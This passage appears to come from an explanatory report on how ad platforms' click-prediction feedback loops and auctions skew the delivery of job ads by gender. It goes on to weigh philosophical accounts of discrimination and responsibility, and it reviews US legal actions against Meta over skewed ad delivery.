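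### When clicks correct the mistake

In the garage example, the model predicted that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women would click, and the ad won 84% of auctions for men and 16% of those for women. Suppose women's true click rate is also 2.0%, but the old records understate their interest because women used to see mechanic ads lower in the feed.

The model starts with 100,000 earlier showings to women, which produced 1,600 clicks. Each month has 100,000 new auctions for each gender, and the prediction for women is their click rate over all showings so far.

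| Month | Predicted click rate for women | Auctions won for women | Men among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.65% | 23% | 78% |
| 3 | 1.71% | 33% | 72% |
| 4 | 1.77% | 44% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.81% | 53% | 61% |
| 6 | 1.85% | 60% | 58% |

Here the loop works in women's favour. Their clicks raise the predicted click rate, so the ad wins more auctions to be shown to women and gets more clicks from them. A model that discarded the old records after the first month would correct its prediction almost at once, because the 16,000 or so new showings to women would already give a click rate close to 2%.

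### When no woman sees the ad

The correction depends on women seeing the ad at least sometimes. If the best rival ad were always worth 3.6 cents, the garage's ad would need a predicted click rate above 1.8% to win. The prediction for women is 1.6%, so no woman would see the ad. The system would then get no new data on whether women click, and the prediction would stay at 1.6% however long the ad ran.

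If the model overestimated women's interest, the ad would win auctions for women, few of them would click, and the prediction would fall. The errors that persist are therefore mostly underestimates.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models this frozen case in hiring. Firms take turns hiring one worker each from a group of candidates. They predict each candidate's skill from visible characteristics, using a separate formula for each social group, and they learn the formulas only from workers already hired. No firm is prejudiced, and the groups are equally skilled. But if the first few minority workers happen to perform badly, later firms underestimate minority candidates, stop hiring them, and never discover the mistake.

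The total loss from bad hires depends on whether the groups are the same size. If they are, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires cuts the average loss per hire to about a tenth. If one group is larger, the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the average does not approach zero.

Variety among candidates helps because firms sometimes hire an outstanding minority candidate even when they underestimate the group. Women with mostly "male" habits could have a similar effect in ad delivery, since the garage's ad still reaches them, but their clicks might improve the model's predictions only for women like themselves. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to ads, because a firm that hires a man has no job left for a woman, while an ad can win separate auctions to reach both.

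### How soon a platform makes up its mind

An ad platform can stop showing an ad on the basis of very little data. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, ran Google ads about employment discrimination, aimed at searches that combined the word "discrimination" with a religion. Within a day, after showing the ads for "Jewish" and "Muslim" 18 and 20 times, Google had rated them as low quality and made them ineligible to appear.

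If 2% of people would click on an ad, there is a 67% chance that nobody clicks in the first 20 showings. A system that rated ads by clicks alone would make many mistakes after so few showings. Google's score also reflects the landing page and how well the ad fits the search, and one of the two rejected ads had received a click. Still, an ad that no longer appears cannot collect the clicks that would improve its rating.

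In their main test, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information about US government jobs to people who searched for any of 865 full names. After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for typically Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% for typically white names. The average click rates were almost the same, at 0.53% and 0.56%. The main difference was that Google had less data on the campaigns for Black names, because people searched for those names less often. As a result, it had given a quality score to only 74% of those campaigns, against 95% of the others, and every score it gave was low. Once the researchers accounted for how often people searched for each name, the racial difference was no longer statistically significant.

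Slow learning kept these ads running longer. It would have the opposite effect on an ad that starts with too low a prediction, because the error would take longer to correct. Men and women are both numerous on the large platforms, so group size alone should not slow learning about women much. But the skew itself can slow it. In the first month of the garage example, the platform collects about five times as much data on men as on women.

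### When the prediction makes itself true

More data would not help if the skew had changed what women want. Suppose women once clicked on mechanic ads at 2.0%, but the platform predicted 1.6% and showed them few. After years of rarely seeing such vacancies, women might come to think of garage work as something for other people, and their click rate might fall to 1.6%. The model would then be accurate, so comparing its predictions with actual clicks would reveal no error.

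Showing the ad to a random sample of women for a month would also give 1.6%. To find out whether past exposure had lowered women's interest, the platform would have to show mechanic ads regularly to a randomly chosen group of women, perhaps for a year, and then compare their interest with that of a similar group who had seen few such ads.

Zhang and Kuhn (2025) point out in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* that if men and women see different vacancies, they will apply for different jobs, and it can look as though they chose differently from the same list. This can happen even if women's interests haven't changed.

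### When a system counts clicks instead of rates

A skew can grow without limit if the system treats how often it looks for something as a measure of how common that thing is. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in software that sends police to places where officers have recorded crimes. Their mathematical model, which uses an urn of coloured balls, is easy to adapt to ads.

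In a simple model, the platform chooses each viewer by drawing a ball from an urn that holds red balls for men and blue balls for women. It puts the ball back and shows the ad to someone of the matching gender. If that person clicks, the platform adds another ball of the same colour. Each click from a man therefore makes the platform more likely to show the ad to men, who then have more chances to click.

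If men and women click at the same rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 20 red and 16 blue, the final share averages 56%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In either case, the system cannot be relied on to detect that the two click rates are equal.

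If the rates differ at all, the colour with the higher rate takes over completely. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the software ends up sending all the police to the district with the 11% rate.

The result describes the very long run, and getting there can take a long time. If r and b are men's and women's click rates, the numbers of red and blue balls grow roughly as follows, where the subscript 0 marks the starting numbers:

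red / red₀ = (blue / blue₀)^(r/b)

If r is 2.0% and b is 1.6%, r/b is 1.25. An urn that starts with 1,000 balls of each colour would then not be 80% red until it held about 256,000 blue balls and a million red ones. If the rates were 11% and 10%, the number of blue balls would have to grow a millionfold before the urn was 80% red.

Discarding old data speeds this up, because the urn stays small and each new ball counts for more. In one set of simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They used the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimates of actual drug use, 56.7% of the police should have gone to one of them, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100%.

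The system can correct for this feedback by accounting for how often it showed the ad to each group. Suppose it shows an ad 900 times to men and 100 times to women, and both click at a rate of 2%. Men produce 18 clicks and women 2, but dividing by showings gives 2% for both. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same correction by discarding records at random. In this example, their method would drop 90% of men's clicks and 10% of women's, leaving an average of 1.8 from each group.

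The models that Meta, LinkedIn and Pinterest describe predict the chance of a click per showing, so they should avoid the simplest form of this problem. But click counts could still affect the predictions through a user's history. A woman with no clicks on mechanic ads may have ignored a hundred of them or never seen one, and a model can't distinguish these cases without a record of past showings.

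In the policing model, residents' own reports of crime also reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it. For job ads, the equivalent might be a woman's own search for mechanic vacancies, which would show her interest even if she had never been shown an ad for one.

### Showings made to gather data

A platform can correct a wrong prediction by sometimes showing an ad to people it does not expect to click, which engineers call exploration. In the example of the frozen prediction, about 5,000 showings to randomly chosen women would distinguish a click rate of 2.0% from one of 1.6% with reasonable confidence. If the lower rate was right, the platform would have earned 0.4 cents less per showing than it would have from the rival ad, or about $20 less in total.

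A platform needs few random showings to test one kind of job ad on one broad group, but many more if it has to repeat the test for thousands of kinds of ad and many small groups of users. It would also need a large sample to find a trained mechanic among women who have no interest in garages.

Another approach adds a bonus to uncertain predictions. Komiyama and Noda propose a hiring subsidy that does this and shrinks as firms learn more about a group. They also propose a version that ends once there is enough data. After that, the variety among candidates is enough for firms to keep learning. This version's total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

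For an ad, the bonus might be twice the standard error, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. If the 1.6% prediction for women came from 10,000 showings, the bonus would raise it to 1.85%, enough to beat the rival at 3.6 cents. With 100,000 showings, it would rise only to 1.68%, and women would still not see the ad. The bonus therefore works when data on women is scarce, but much less well when the platform has plenty of misleading data.

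Komiyama and Noda are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate for each vacancy. An interview can reveal skill that the formula missed, but reserving one for a minority candidate may keep a better majority candidate from being interviewed. They find that this drawback is smaller if the rule is temporary.

Some advertising systems already explore permanently. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a search platform that adjusts how many ads it shows. It keeps fixed shares of its users in groups where that number never changes, so it always has data on each option. This system does not explore by gender, but it shows that a working platform can reserve part of its traffic for learning.

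### Early clicks are probably not the main cause

The timing of the skew in *Discrimination through optimization*, including its reversal after the mid-run image swap, is evidence against early clicks as its main cause. Early clicks could still add to a skew in a longer campaign.

*Into the Unknown* describes a real Google campaign in which the small-business ads that aimed for clicks ran for 31 weeks. Men received 55% of the showings to people whose gender Google had inferred. They also clicked at a higher rate, so a feedback loop could have increased their share over time, though an average of 55% over the whole period makes it unlikely that a large skew developed early on. But these were search ads, which reach only people who have typed in a related query, so delivery on a social network could differ.

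Zhang and Kuhn measured feedback more directly, in job recommendations rather than paid ads. In 2020 and 2021, they created 2,240 fictitious job seekers on China's four largest job boards, in pairs identical except for gender and name. They recorded the jobs each board recommended before the profiles had done anything. Each profile then applied for the top ten jobs on its list, in three rounds two weeks apart. The profiles always followed the recommendations, including stereotyped ones that real job seekers might ignore, so any feedback loop had a good chance to grow.

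The share of recommendations that only one profile in a pair received rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. Most gender gaps in job content, including those in pay, experience and company size, did not grow significantly. The exception was the gap in stereotypically female wording, such as "patient" or "careful", which grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations. The largest increase came before the profiles had applied for anything, when recruiters' reactions were the only new source of feedback.

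The initial gaps were large enough to account for nearly all of the average gap over the experiment. The boards must also have used the profiles' declared gender, which Chinese law allows, because the two profiles in each pair had no other substantive differences. This is good evidence that feedback between users and software can strengthen a stereotype, but the effect was small and limited to one kind of content.

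### The training loop is an inference

When an ad's delivery is skewed from the start, responses to previous ads are an obvious source of the skew. Platforms train their models on such responses, and outside researchers have measured skewed delivery. But no one has observed whether skewed delivery of past job ads made later predictions more skewed than they would otherwise have been.

The model could have learned the same association from how people respond to ordinary posts, or from software trained on other material to interpret words and pictures. The association could also reflect a real difference in interest that predates the platform. The results of the paired ads that Imana and colleagues ran for Domino's and Instacart are consistent with a training loop, but also with these other explanations.

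MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, which summarises a Dutch decision against Meta, describes a risk that learning from clicks will reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

Research on advertising systems supports the general mechanism. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) used real click data from the advertising company Avazu to simulate a business that replaces its models over time. One model chose which ads to show, and the researchers trained six new models on the resulting data. The simulated business could not see how users would respond to a new model's choices until it deployed that model. Similarly, an ad platform cannot see how women would have responded to a mechanic ad they were not shown.

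Engineers also warn of a feedback loop in bidding. Some systems raise the bid for users whose predicted chance of a purchase or application is above average and lower it for everyone else. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that the loop arises if the system calculates that average only from auctions it has won. Suppose the prediction averages 1.80% for all eligible users but 1.94% for those who saw the ad. Using the higher figure would cut every bid by about 7%. The ad would then lose more auctions for users with low predictions, which would raise the average again.

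In the garage example, a lower bid also meant a smaller share of women. The guide does not discuss gender, and it describes the hazard without measuring how often it occurs. As a remedy, it recommends calculating the average from every auction the ad could have entered, including those it lost.

The platforms could test the training loop themselves. They could train one copy of a model on ordinary delivery records and another on records of ads shown to randomly chosen users, then compare the two copies' predictions for men and women on the same job ads.

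### From seeing an ad to getting a job

The labour-market loop has the most steps, and some have stronger evidence than others. Women certainly have fewer chances to click on an ad when it is shown to them less often. In the 191-country test of a STEM careers ad, the ad was shown to women about 548,000 fewer times than to men. If it had been shown to both equally often and women had kept clicking at the same rate, they would have clicked about 970 more times. The increase would have been smaller if the women who missed the ad were less interested than those who saw it.

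A woman who doesn't click on a job ad may still apply, because she may find the same vacancy on a job site or through a friend. Economists have studied how men and women respond to job features such as distance, flexible hours and competition, but Zhang and Kuhn note that people must know about a job before they can respond to it. Their audit measured which jobs the boards recommended, but not how the recommendations changed what real people applied for.

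On one of the Chinese boards in 2018, 82% of the CVs that recruiters downloaded came from applicants, and the rest came from recruiters' own searches. If this is typical, employers are unlikely to make up for a skewed ad by finding the women it didn't reach.

The effect on the workforce would still be slow. Suppose a fifth of newly hired mechanics find their jobs through these ads, and new hires fill a tenth of all mechanic jobs each year. If a more even audience raised women's share of the hires made through ads by 10 percentage points, their share of all new hires would rise by 2 points, and their share of all mechanics by 0.2 points in a year. A change that small would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in training, pay or working hours, and its effect on how often women click the ads would be even harder to detect.

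The link from exposure to applications is easier to measure. A platform could withhold a job ad from a random half of the eligible women and, with the employer's help, count how many women in each half applied by any route. Both halves would include women who would have found the vacancy anyway, so the difference between the two counts would show how many applications the ad added.

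## When a skew counts as discrimination

Calling a skew discrimination takes a judgement as well as a measurement. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues do not claim that a skew is wrong in itself. They write that showing a cosmetics ad mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to have legal consequences, while a skew in ads for jobs or housing is "potentially discriminatory". Whether the skew in a particular job ad is discriminatory depends on what caused it and on who ought to have seen the ad.

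### Four ads with the same audience

Imagine a delivery firm that advertises for drivers. The eligible audience is 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and the budget is enough to reach 5,000 people. The ad reaches 4,000 men and 1,000 women, so its audience is 80% male. An eligible man had an 8% chance of seeing it and an eligible woman had a 2% chance. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- Gender: the platform's model has a field for gender, and predicts less interest from women because of it.
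- Interests: the model has no such field, but it favours people who follow football clubs and watch videos about cars, and most of them are men.
- Price: the model predicts the same response from everyone, but shops bid more to reach women, so the firm loses most of the auctions for them.
- Licence: the job requires a lorry licence, which 8,000 of the men and 2,000 of the women hold. The platform shows the ad only to licence holders, and half the men and half the women who hold one see it.

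In the gender, interests and price cases, the job needs only an ordinary driving licence, which men and women are equally likely to have.

The Chinese job boards that Zhang and Kuhn audited used workers' declared gender. Targeting by interests can have a similar effect. In *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) targeted a Google housing ad at interests that served as proxies for gender, and men received 75% of its more than 23,000 impressions.

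### What "because of" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging a person because of a trait they have. Most disagreement about the four driver ads is about the words "because of".

On one reading, discrimination depends on motive. A trait such as gender has to be among the reasons someone acted, though it need not be the main one. An employer who fires a woman because women her age often take maternity leave discriminates by sex, even if the employer only wants a fully staffed office. By the same logic, engineers who give a model the gender field only to improve its predictions are still acting partly on gender.

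The interests case is harder to judge by motive, because the platform might use football clubs for several reasons. Datta and colleagues distinguish between selecting on gender itself, on a proxy chosen because it is a proxy, on a known correlate chosen for some other reason, and on a correlate that nobody has noticed. Only the first two clearly involve a gender-related motive. A model trained on thousands of signals probably relies mostly on correlates that nobody has noticed.

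On the other reading, "because of" refers to cause, and the usual test is what would have happened if the person had lacked the trait. The price case meets this test. If a woman in the eligible audience had been a man, shops would have bid less for her attention, and her chance of seeing the ad would have been 8% instead of 2%. This is true even if nobody at the firm or the platform thought about her gender.

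The test gives no clear answer about interests. If we imagine the same woman as a man with her interests unchanged, she still misses the ad. But if we imagine that she had grown up as a boy, she might well follow a football club and so see the ad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu (2025) that this problem is general. Before applying the test, one has to decide which facts about a person are part of their sex, and the test was meant to settle much of that question.

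Indirect discrimination concerns how a practice affects groups. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have one. The rule is the same for everyone, and the employer may never think about race. Likewise, a platform can't defend itself just by saying its inputs are neutral. If those inputs produce a practice that works against women, the platform has to justify the practice.

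All four driver ads put women at a disadvantage, so whether each counts as discrimination under this heading depends on its justification. The licence requirement has a good justification. But *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that allowing justifications is also a weakness. A ride-hailing company might defend face recognition that makes more errors with some groups by arguing that it is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. A platform therefore has an incentive to describe a set of interests as neutral, even if together they identify women almost as well as a gender field would.

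### What would make it wrong

The generic definition is morally neutral, so an ad could meet it and still be acceptable. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen judges discrimination by the harm it does, giving extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. He focuses on traits that shape how people treat one another in many parts of life, such as sex and race, and on acts that belong to a wider pattern. One driver ad that reaches 1,500 fewer women than an evenly split ad would does little harm, but thousands of such ads could do a lot. A standard objection is that each contribution to the pattern is too small to matter. This objection applies better to the delivery firm, which placed one ad, than to a platform that uses the same system to deliver job ads on a huge scale.

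Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give someone's interests the same weight as other people's. This is difficult to apply to an auction that ranks ads by bids and predicted clicks, because it gives no weight to any man's or woman's need for a job. Its designers might be disrespectful if they knew that women were missing job ads and did not care.

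Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, takes a different approach, which suits prediction better. Injustice can make data inaccurate, as when biased managers give good female employees poor reviews. Data can also accurately record the effects of injustice. Her example is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die in the coming year. The insurer did not cause the abuse, but it uses the abuse as a reason to make her worse off. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She argues that it always counts against an action, though other reasons can outweigh it. In hiring, it may only decide between candidates who are nearly equal.

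The table applies these ideas to the four ads.

| Cause of the skew | Did anyone act on gender? | Would a man have had a better chance? | Is there a good justification? | Does it compound injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender field | Yes, if engineers chose to use it | Yes | Only accuracy, which is weak for a job ad | Probably |
| Interests | Only if someone chose them as proxies | Depends on whether his interests would differ | Depends on how well they identify likely applicants | Probably, in part |
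| Price | Only the shops, in order to sell goods | Yes | Only revenue | Perhaps slightly |
| Licence | No | Depends on whether he would hold a licence | Yes, if the job really needs one | Yes, if women were kept out of training, but safety matters more |

The gender case is discrimination on nearly every view, and the licence case is acceptable on most of them. The main dispute is about skews caused by interests and prices, which are also the explanations that best fit the audit evidence.

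### Nobody intended it

The most common defence is that no one wanted the skew, because the delivery firm wanted drivers, the shops wanted customers, and the platform wanted clicks.

Kim (2020), in *Manipulating Opportunity*, argues that platforms are responsible for effects they did not intend, because they decide what their algorithms should maximise, which is typically revenue. That decision affects which vacancies a user sees. Kim cites Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) on the many choices involved in building a predictive model. Many of those choices involve value judgements that the engineers may not notice.

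A platform may also foresee a skew that it does not intend. Researchers have been publishing evidence of skewed delivery of job ads for years, so a platform that changes nothing can hardly say that it did not expect the skew.

Intention seems to affect how much blame someone deserves. Hellman thinks explicitly classifying people by sex is more likely to demean them, and that this is a reason for stricter rules against it. But a woman who misses the ad loses the same opportunity whether or not anyone intended to exclude her, so a lack of intention is a better defence against punishment than against a request to fix the system.

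### Relevance and averages

Platforms also argue that relevant ads serve users. This is true for a woman who does not want to drive for a living. She is better off seeing an ad for something she wants, and it would be odd to say that the platform has wronged her.

Choosing ads by predicted relevance benefits users only if the predictions are about them as individuals. It does not benefit a woman who would have applied but is judged by how other women behave. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from the group to which they can be assigned. The trained mechanic in the earlier example had a 50% chance of clicking, but the model gave her 1.6%, the average for women.

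Treating people differently because of a trait can be discrimination even when the trait is relevant to a business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers by hiring workers of a certain race. Race then affects the owner's profits, but refusing to hire those workers is still discrimination. Low click rates among women are far more innocent than customers' racism, but a woman who isn't shown a job ad because of them has as little control over other women's clicks as the rejected workers have over the customers' racism.

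Every selection relies on generalisations to some extent. Even a lorry licence is only a rough guide to who drives well, so using averages is not objectionable in itself. The objection is stronger if people have long treated the group differently at work, as they have women, and if the platform could find out more about the individual at a reasonable cost.

Replacing gender with interests changes who loses out. In the earlier example with three habits, 216 men missed the job ad because they did not have mostly "male" habits. Wachter (2019) argues in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* that such men should have a claim too. She defines discrimination by association as treating someone significantly worse because of their link to a protected group, and one of her examples is not being shown an ad. The link can be an assumed gender or an affinity,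 so the person does not have to belong to the group.

This means a platform can't defend a skew by saying that it sorted people by their interests rather than their gender. It also makes the boundaries harder to draw, since nearly every interest is a little more common in one gender. In other work, Wachter notes that groups created by algorithms have no legal protection unless they map onto an existing protected group, which they rarely do. An audience that is 80% male is relatively easy to map, but a cluster of dog owners who play video games at night would be much harder.

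### Differences in interest

Men and women want different jobs, on average. Some argue that if fewer women want driving jobs, a mostly male audience for a driving job ad reflects their choices, and the platform should not override them.

Past exclusion can look like preference. Kim argues that predictions based only on past behaviour are likely to reproduce the division of jobs by race and gender, because they ignore the social forces behind that behaviour. Hellman similarly argues that women may choose lower-paid fields more often, but that this could be partly because others steered them there.

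No one knows how much of the difference in interest comes from injustice, and Hellman accepts that her claim about causes involves some supposition. She thinks the best available evidence is enough to give someone a reason to act differently, though the reason is weaker if the evidence is weaker. But treating every woman's lack of interest in lorries as a product of injustice would mean not taking these women seriously.

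The two sides are easier to reconcile if we separate a woman's own choices from those of other women. If she has hidden three ads for driving jobs, the platform can reasonably stop showing them to her, whatever shaped her preference. The reply about past exclusion is strongest when she has never seen such an ad, because the platform can then predict her interest only from other people's behaviour.

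### An ad that nobody knows they missed

A woman who isn't shown a job ad can still find the vacancy on a job site and apply, with the same chance as a man who saw the ad. This is a good reason to regard skewed delivery as less serious than rejecting women who apply.

But people cannot apply for a job they never hear about. Employers have always placed ads where they expected to find the workers they wanted, and Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues explain how this differs from delivery by a platform. An employer who advertises in a newspaper with a broad readership can be sure of reaching a broad audience. A woman curious about the jobs in a men's magazine can buy the magazine, and journalists can read it too.

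To avoid the skew on Facebook, a woman would have to change her stated gender, which is always public. She could delete some of the interests Facebook has inferred, but not its negative inferences, such as that she is "not interested in working at a lumber yard". Neither she nor the employer would know that such an inference had kept her from seeing an ad.

Philosophers distinguish between local and global disadvantage. A woman who loses one job and then finds a better one is better off overall, but she was still disadvantaged with respect to the first. Similarly, a woman who misses an ad for a driving job loses a chance to learn of that vacancy, even if she later finds other work. The value of that chance depends on where else the firm has advertised.

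### Who should have seen the ad

Many of these arguments are about the baseline. Saying that women were under-represented among an ad's viewers requires a view of how many women should have seen it. Under each of the three main baselines, men and women in some group should have the same chance of seeing the ad. The group can be all eligible users, those who are qualified, or those who are interested.

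Parity among all viewers is the easiest to check, but it works badly for the lorry job. An even split would mean 2,500 men and 2,500 women. Only 2,000 of the eligible women have the licence, so at least 500 of the women who saw the ad could not take the job. Even if the platform showed the ad to every licensed woman, a licensed man would have at most a 31% chance of seeing it, which seems unfair to him.

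Parity among the qualified solves this problem. Half the licensed men and half the licensed women saw the lorry ad, so the 80% male audience passes. Imana and colleagues chose a baseline of this kind partly because US law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account. For jobs that nearly anyone can do, this test gives almost the same result as parity among all viewers, and the driver ads in the gender, interests and price cases fail both tests.

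The weak point is how "qualified" is defined. An employer might ask for five years' experience when one would do, and so exclude people who have only recently been able to enter the trade. An ad can also prompt someone to get a licence. If the firm pays for lorry training, the relevant group is everyone who could complete it, not just existing licence holders.

Parity among the interested is the baseline that favours platforms most, but the garage example does not meet it. Men were 56% of the people who would have clicked but 84% of the viewers. A woman who wanted the job had a 16% chance of seeing the ad, compared with 84% for a man who wanted it. The difference in interest, even if it is real and innocent, therefore does not justify the skew that the auction produced.

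A model given only people's gender cannot meet this standard unless it ignores gender. In the driver example, interested women would have a 2% chance and interested men an 8% chance, the same as everyone else of their gender, even if men were four times as likely to want the job. The interests case could pass only if following football picks out women who want to drive as reliably as it picks out men who do, which seems unlikely.

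Measuring interest is the harder problem. Clicks are a poor measure because they come only from people the platform chose to show the ad. A survey or a person's own job searches would be better, though someone may have no interest in a job until an ad describes it. *Discrimination through optimization* mentions a possible compromise, preference-informed fairness, which relaxes the demand for equal treatment when people prefer what they get instead. This would let a platform show a woman fewer driving jobs if she would rather see nursing jobs, but the platform would need to know her own preferences rather than the average for women.

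Parity among qualified people therefore seems the best starting point for job ads, provided the requirements are genuine. A platform could reasonably depart from it for people whose own behaviour shows that they do not want the work. The skew caused by ad prices fails every baseline, because the women were as qualified and as interested as the men. It is the clearest example of a skew that no one intended and that has no justification from the point of view of job seekers.

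### Who is responsible

Datta and colleagues list the parties who could have caused the skew that an earlier study found in Google's job ads. The platform could have programmed it, the advertiser could have asked for it, rival advertisers could have outbid that advertiser to reach women, or other users' clicks could have trained the system to produce it. Several of these could have happened at once. They leave out the people who received the ads because they do not accept that telling Google their gender makes someone partly responsible.

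One analysis examines when a platform loses its legal immunity for content that others supply. Its answers depend on who made the decision, which also matters morally. If an advertiser chooses to show an ad only to men, the analysis attributes the decision to the advertiser and treats the platform as having only offered an option, though it describes this conclusion as troubling. If a model favours men without being instructed to, the decision is the platform's. If the advertiser picks keywords, the answer depends on which keywords and on how the platform uses them.

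They treat the price case like the one in which the model decides alone. Rival advertisers choose what to pay but do not control who sees an ad, so Google would be as responsible as if there had been no bidding. This argument leaves something out, since without the higher bids there would be no skew. But a shop that bids to show its ads to women has no way of knowing that it has displaced a job ad, and could not prevent this without giving up customers. The platform wrote the rules of the auction, can see the result, and could give job ads different rules. Users are excused for the same reason. A man who clicks on an ad for a driving job has done nothing wrong, and he did not decide that his click would be used as evidence about other men.

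An employer that chooses the objective of reaching likely applicants has, in a sense, requested the skew that follows, and Imana and colleagues consider it debatable who is responsible. They suggest that the platform may have a duty to prevent such a skew or to stop offering that objective for job ads. That seems right, because the platform shows employers a menu of objectives without warning them how each one affects the gender mix.

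Employers also face what Datta and colleagues call a dilemma. They must not advertise in a way that suggests a preference for men, but they cannot control who receives their ads. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance the delivery of their STEM ad by running separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the campaigns. However, Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers. A firm that sees that 80% of its ad's viewers are men can raise its budget, choose the reach objective or advertise elsewhere too, so it has less excuse for doing nothing.

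Dividing responsibility by cause is also difficult because outsiders seldom know the cause. In the Google study, simulated male users received ads for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times and simulated female users 318 times. The advertiser, a career coaching service, said it had targeted experienced, highly paid people over 45 and had not selected by gender. But the simulated users had all browsed in the same way, so differences in their apparent age or income could not explain the gap. Datta and colleagues could not determine who had caused it without records that only Google and its advertisers held. Partly because such causes are hard to prove, Kim would rather have regulators check these systems in advance than rely on people to sue afterwards.

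## What US law says about platforms and job advertisers

No US court appears to have decided whether a platform breaks federal law by showing a neutral job ad mostly to men. The closest cases ended in settlements or concern ads for housing, insurance and education. They still show that a woman who missed a job ad would have to establish that a law covers the platform, not just the employer, and that it forbids the kind of discrimination she alleges. The platform could argue that it had a good reason for the skew, or that federal law protects it from suits over ads that other companies wrote.

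### From targeting to delivery

In 2018, the Communications Workers of America union and several workers filed dozens of charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. They accused employers of using Facebook's targeting settings to hide job ads from women or older people. According to *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), the EEOC concluded in 2019 that employers break the law by "limiting the audience for their advertisement to male and younger applicants".

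Facebook settled with the union and the National Fair Housing Alliance in March 2019. It agreed to end gender targeting for job ads and to scan all ads to find job ads that advertisers had not labelled as such. The settlement did not cover ad delivery.

On March 28, 2019, the US housing department charged Facebook with letting advertisers use targeting to exclude people from housing ads, and with steering delivery itself towards the groups it thought most likely to respond. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and negotiations lasted until June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta and settled on the same day. This was the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to its announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

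The Department of Justice alleged that Meta's delivery system relied partly on sex, race and other protected characteristics. Its researchers had found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than identical ads picturing a white family. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta admitted nothing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System.

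The settlement did not cover job ads because the department brought all its claims under the Fair Housing Act. It also left other federal agencies free to pursue their own claims. Meta voluntarily extended the changes to job ads. In August 2022, Cormican announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that the company was "choosing" to retire the audience tool for job and credit ads too. Meta began applying the new delivery system to job ads the following year.

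### The truck drivers' charge

In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking, a group that represents women drivers, filed the main US complaint about the delivery of job ads, a charge against Meta with the EEOC. Its lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, had collected more than 75 real job ads open to adults of all genders. Men made up over 99% of the people who saw an ad for a fleet mechanic in Chicago, but only 2% of those who saw an ad for a school administrative assistant.

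Facebook could blame employers for such figures, since employers can still target people by interest. The lawyers therefore looked up the share of women among users with interests that an employer in each trade might have targeted.

| Interest | Women among users with the interest | Women among viewers of job ads in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 51% | 3% to 17% |
| Landscaping | 49% | 3% to 11% |
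| Trucks | 41% | 5% to 12% |

This is good evidence that targeting by interest did not cause most of the skew in these ads, but weaker evidence about job ads in general. Facebook publishes the gender of an ad's viewers only if it has classed the ad as political or about social issues, which is unusual for a job ad, and the lawyers chose their examples to support a complaint. Meta has the same figures for every job ad, and the lawyers pointed out that the EEOC could ask for them.

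In its public reply, Meta called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said it was working with civil rights groups, academics and regulators, Insurance Journal reported in *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022).

### Is a platform an employment agency?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against sex discrimination at work. Its rules on job ads apply to employers and employment agencies. It defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, "to procure employees for an employer". Meta is not the employer in these cases, so the truck drivers have to show that it is an employment agency.

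When workers previously sued Facebook over job ads, the company compared itself to a newspaper that prints classified ads. The comparison has some force because Facebook sells job ads much as it sells ads for shoes, and it does not interview candidates or recommend them to employers.

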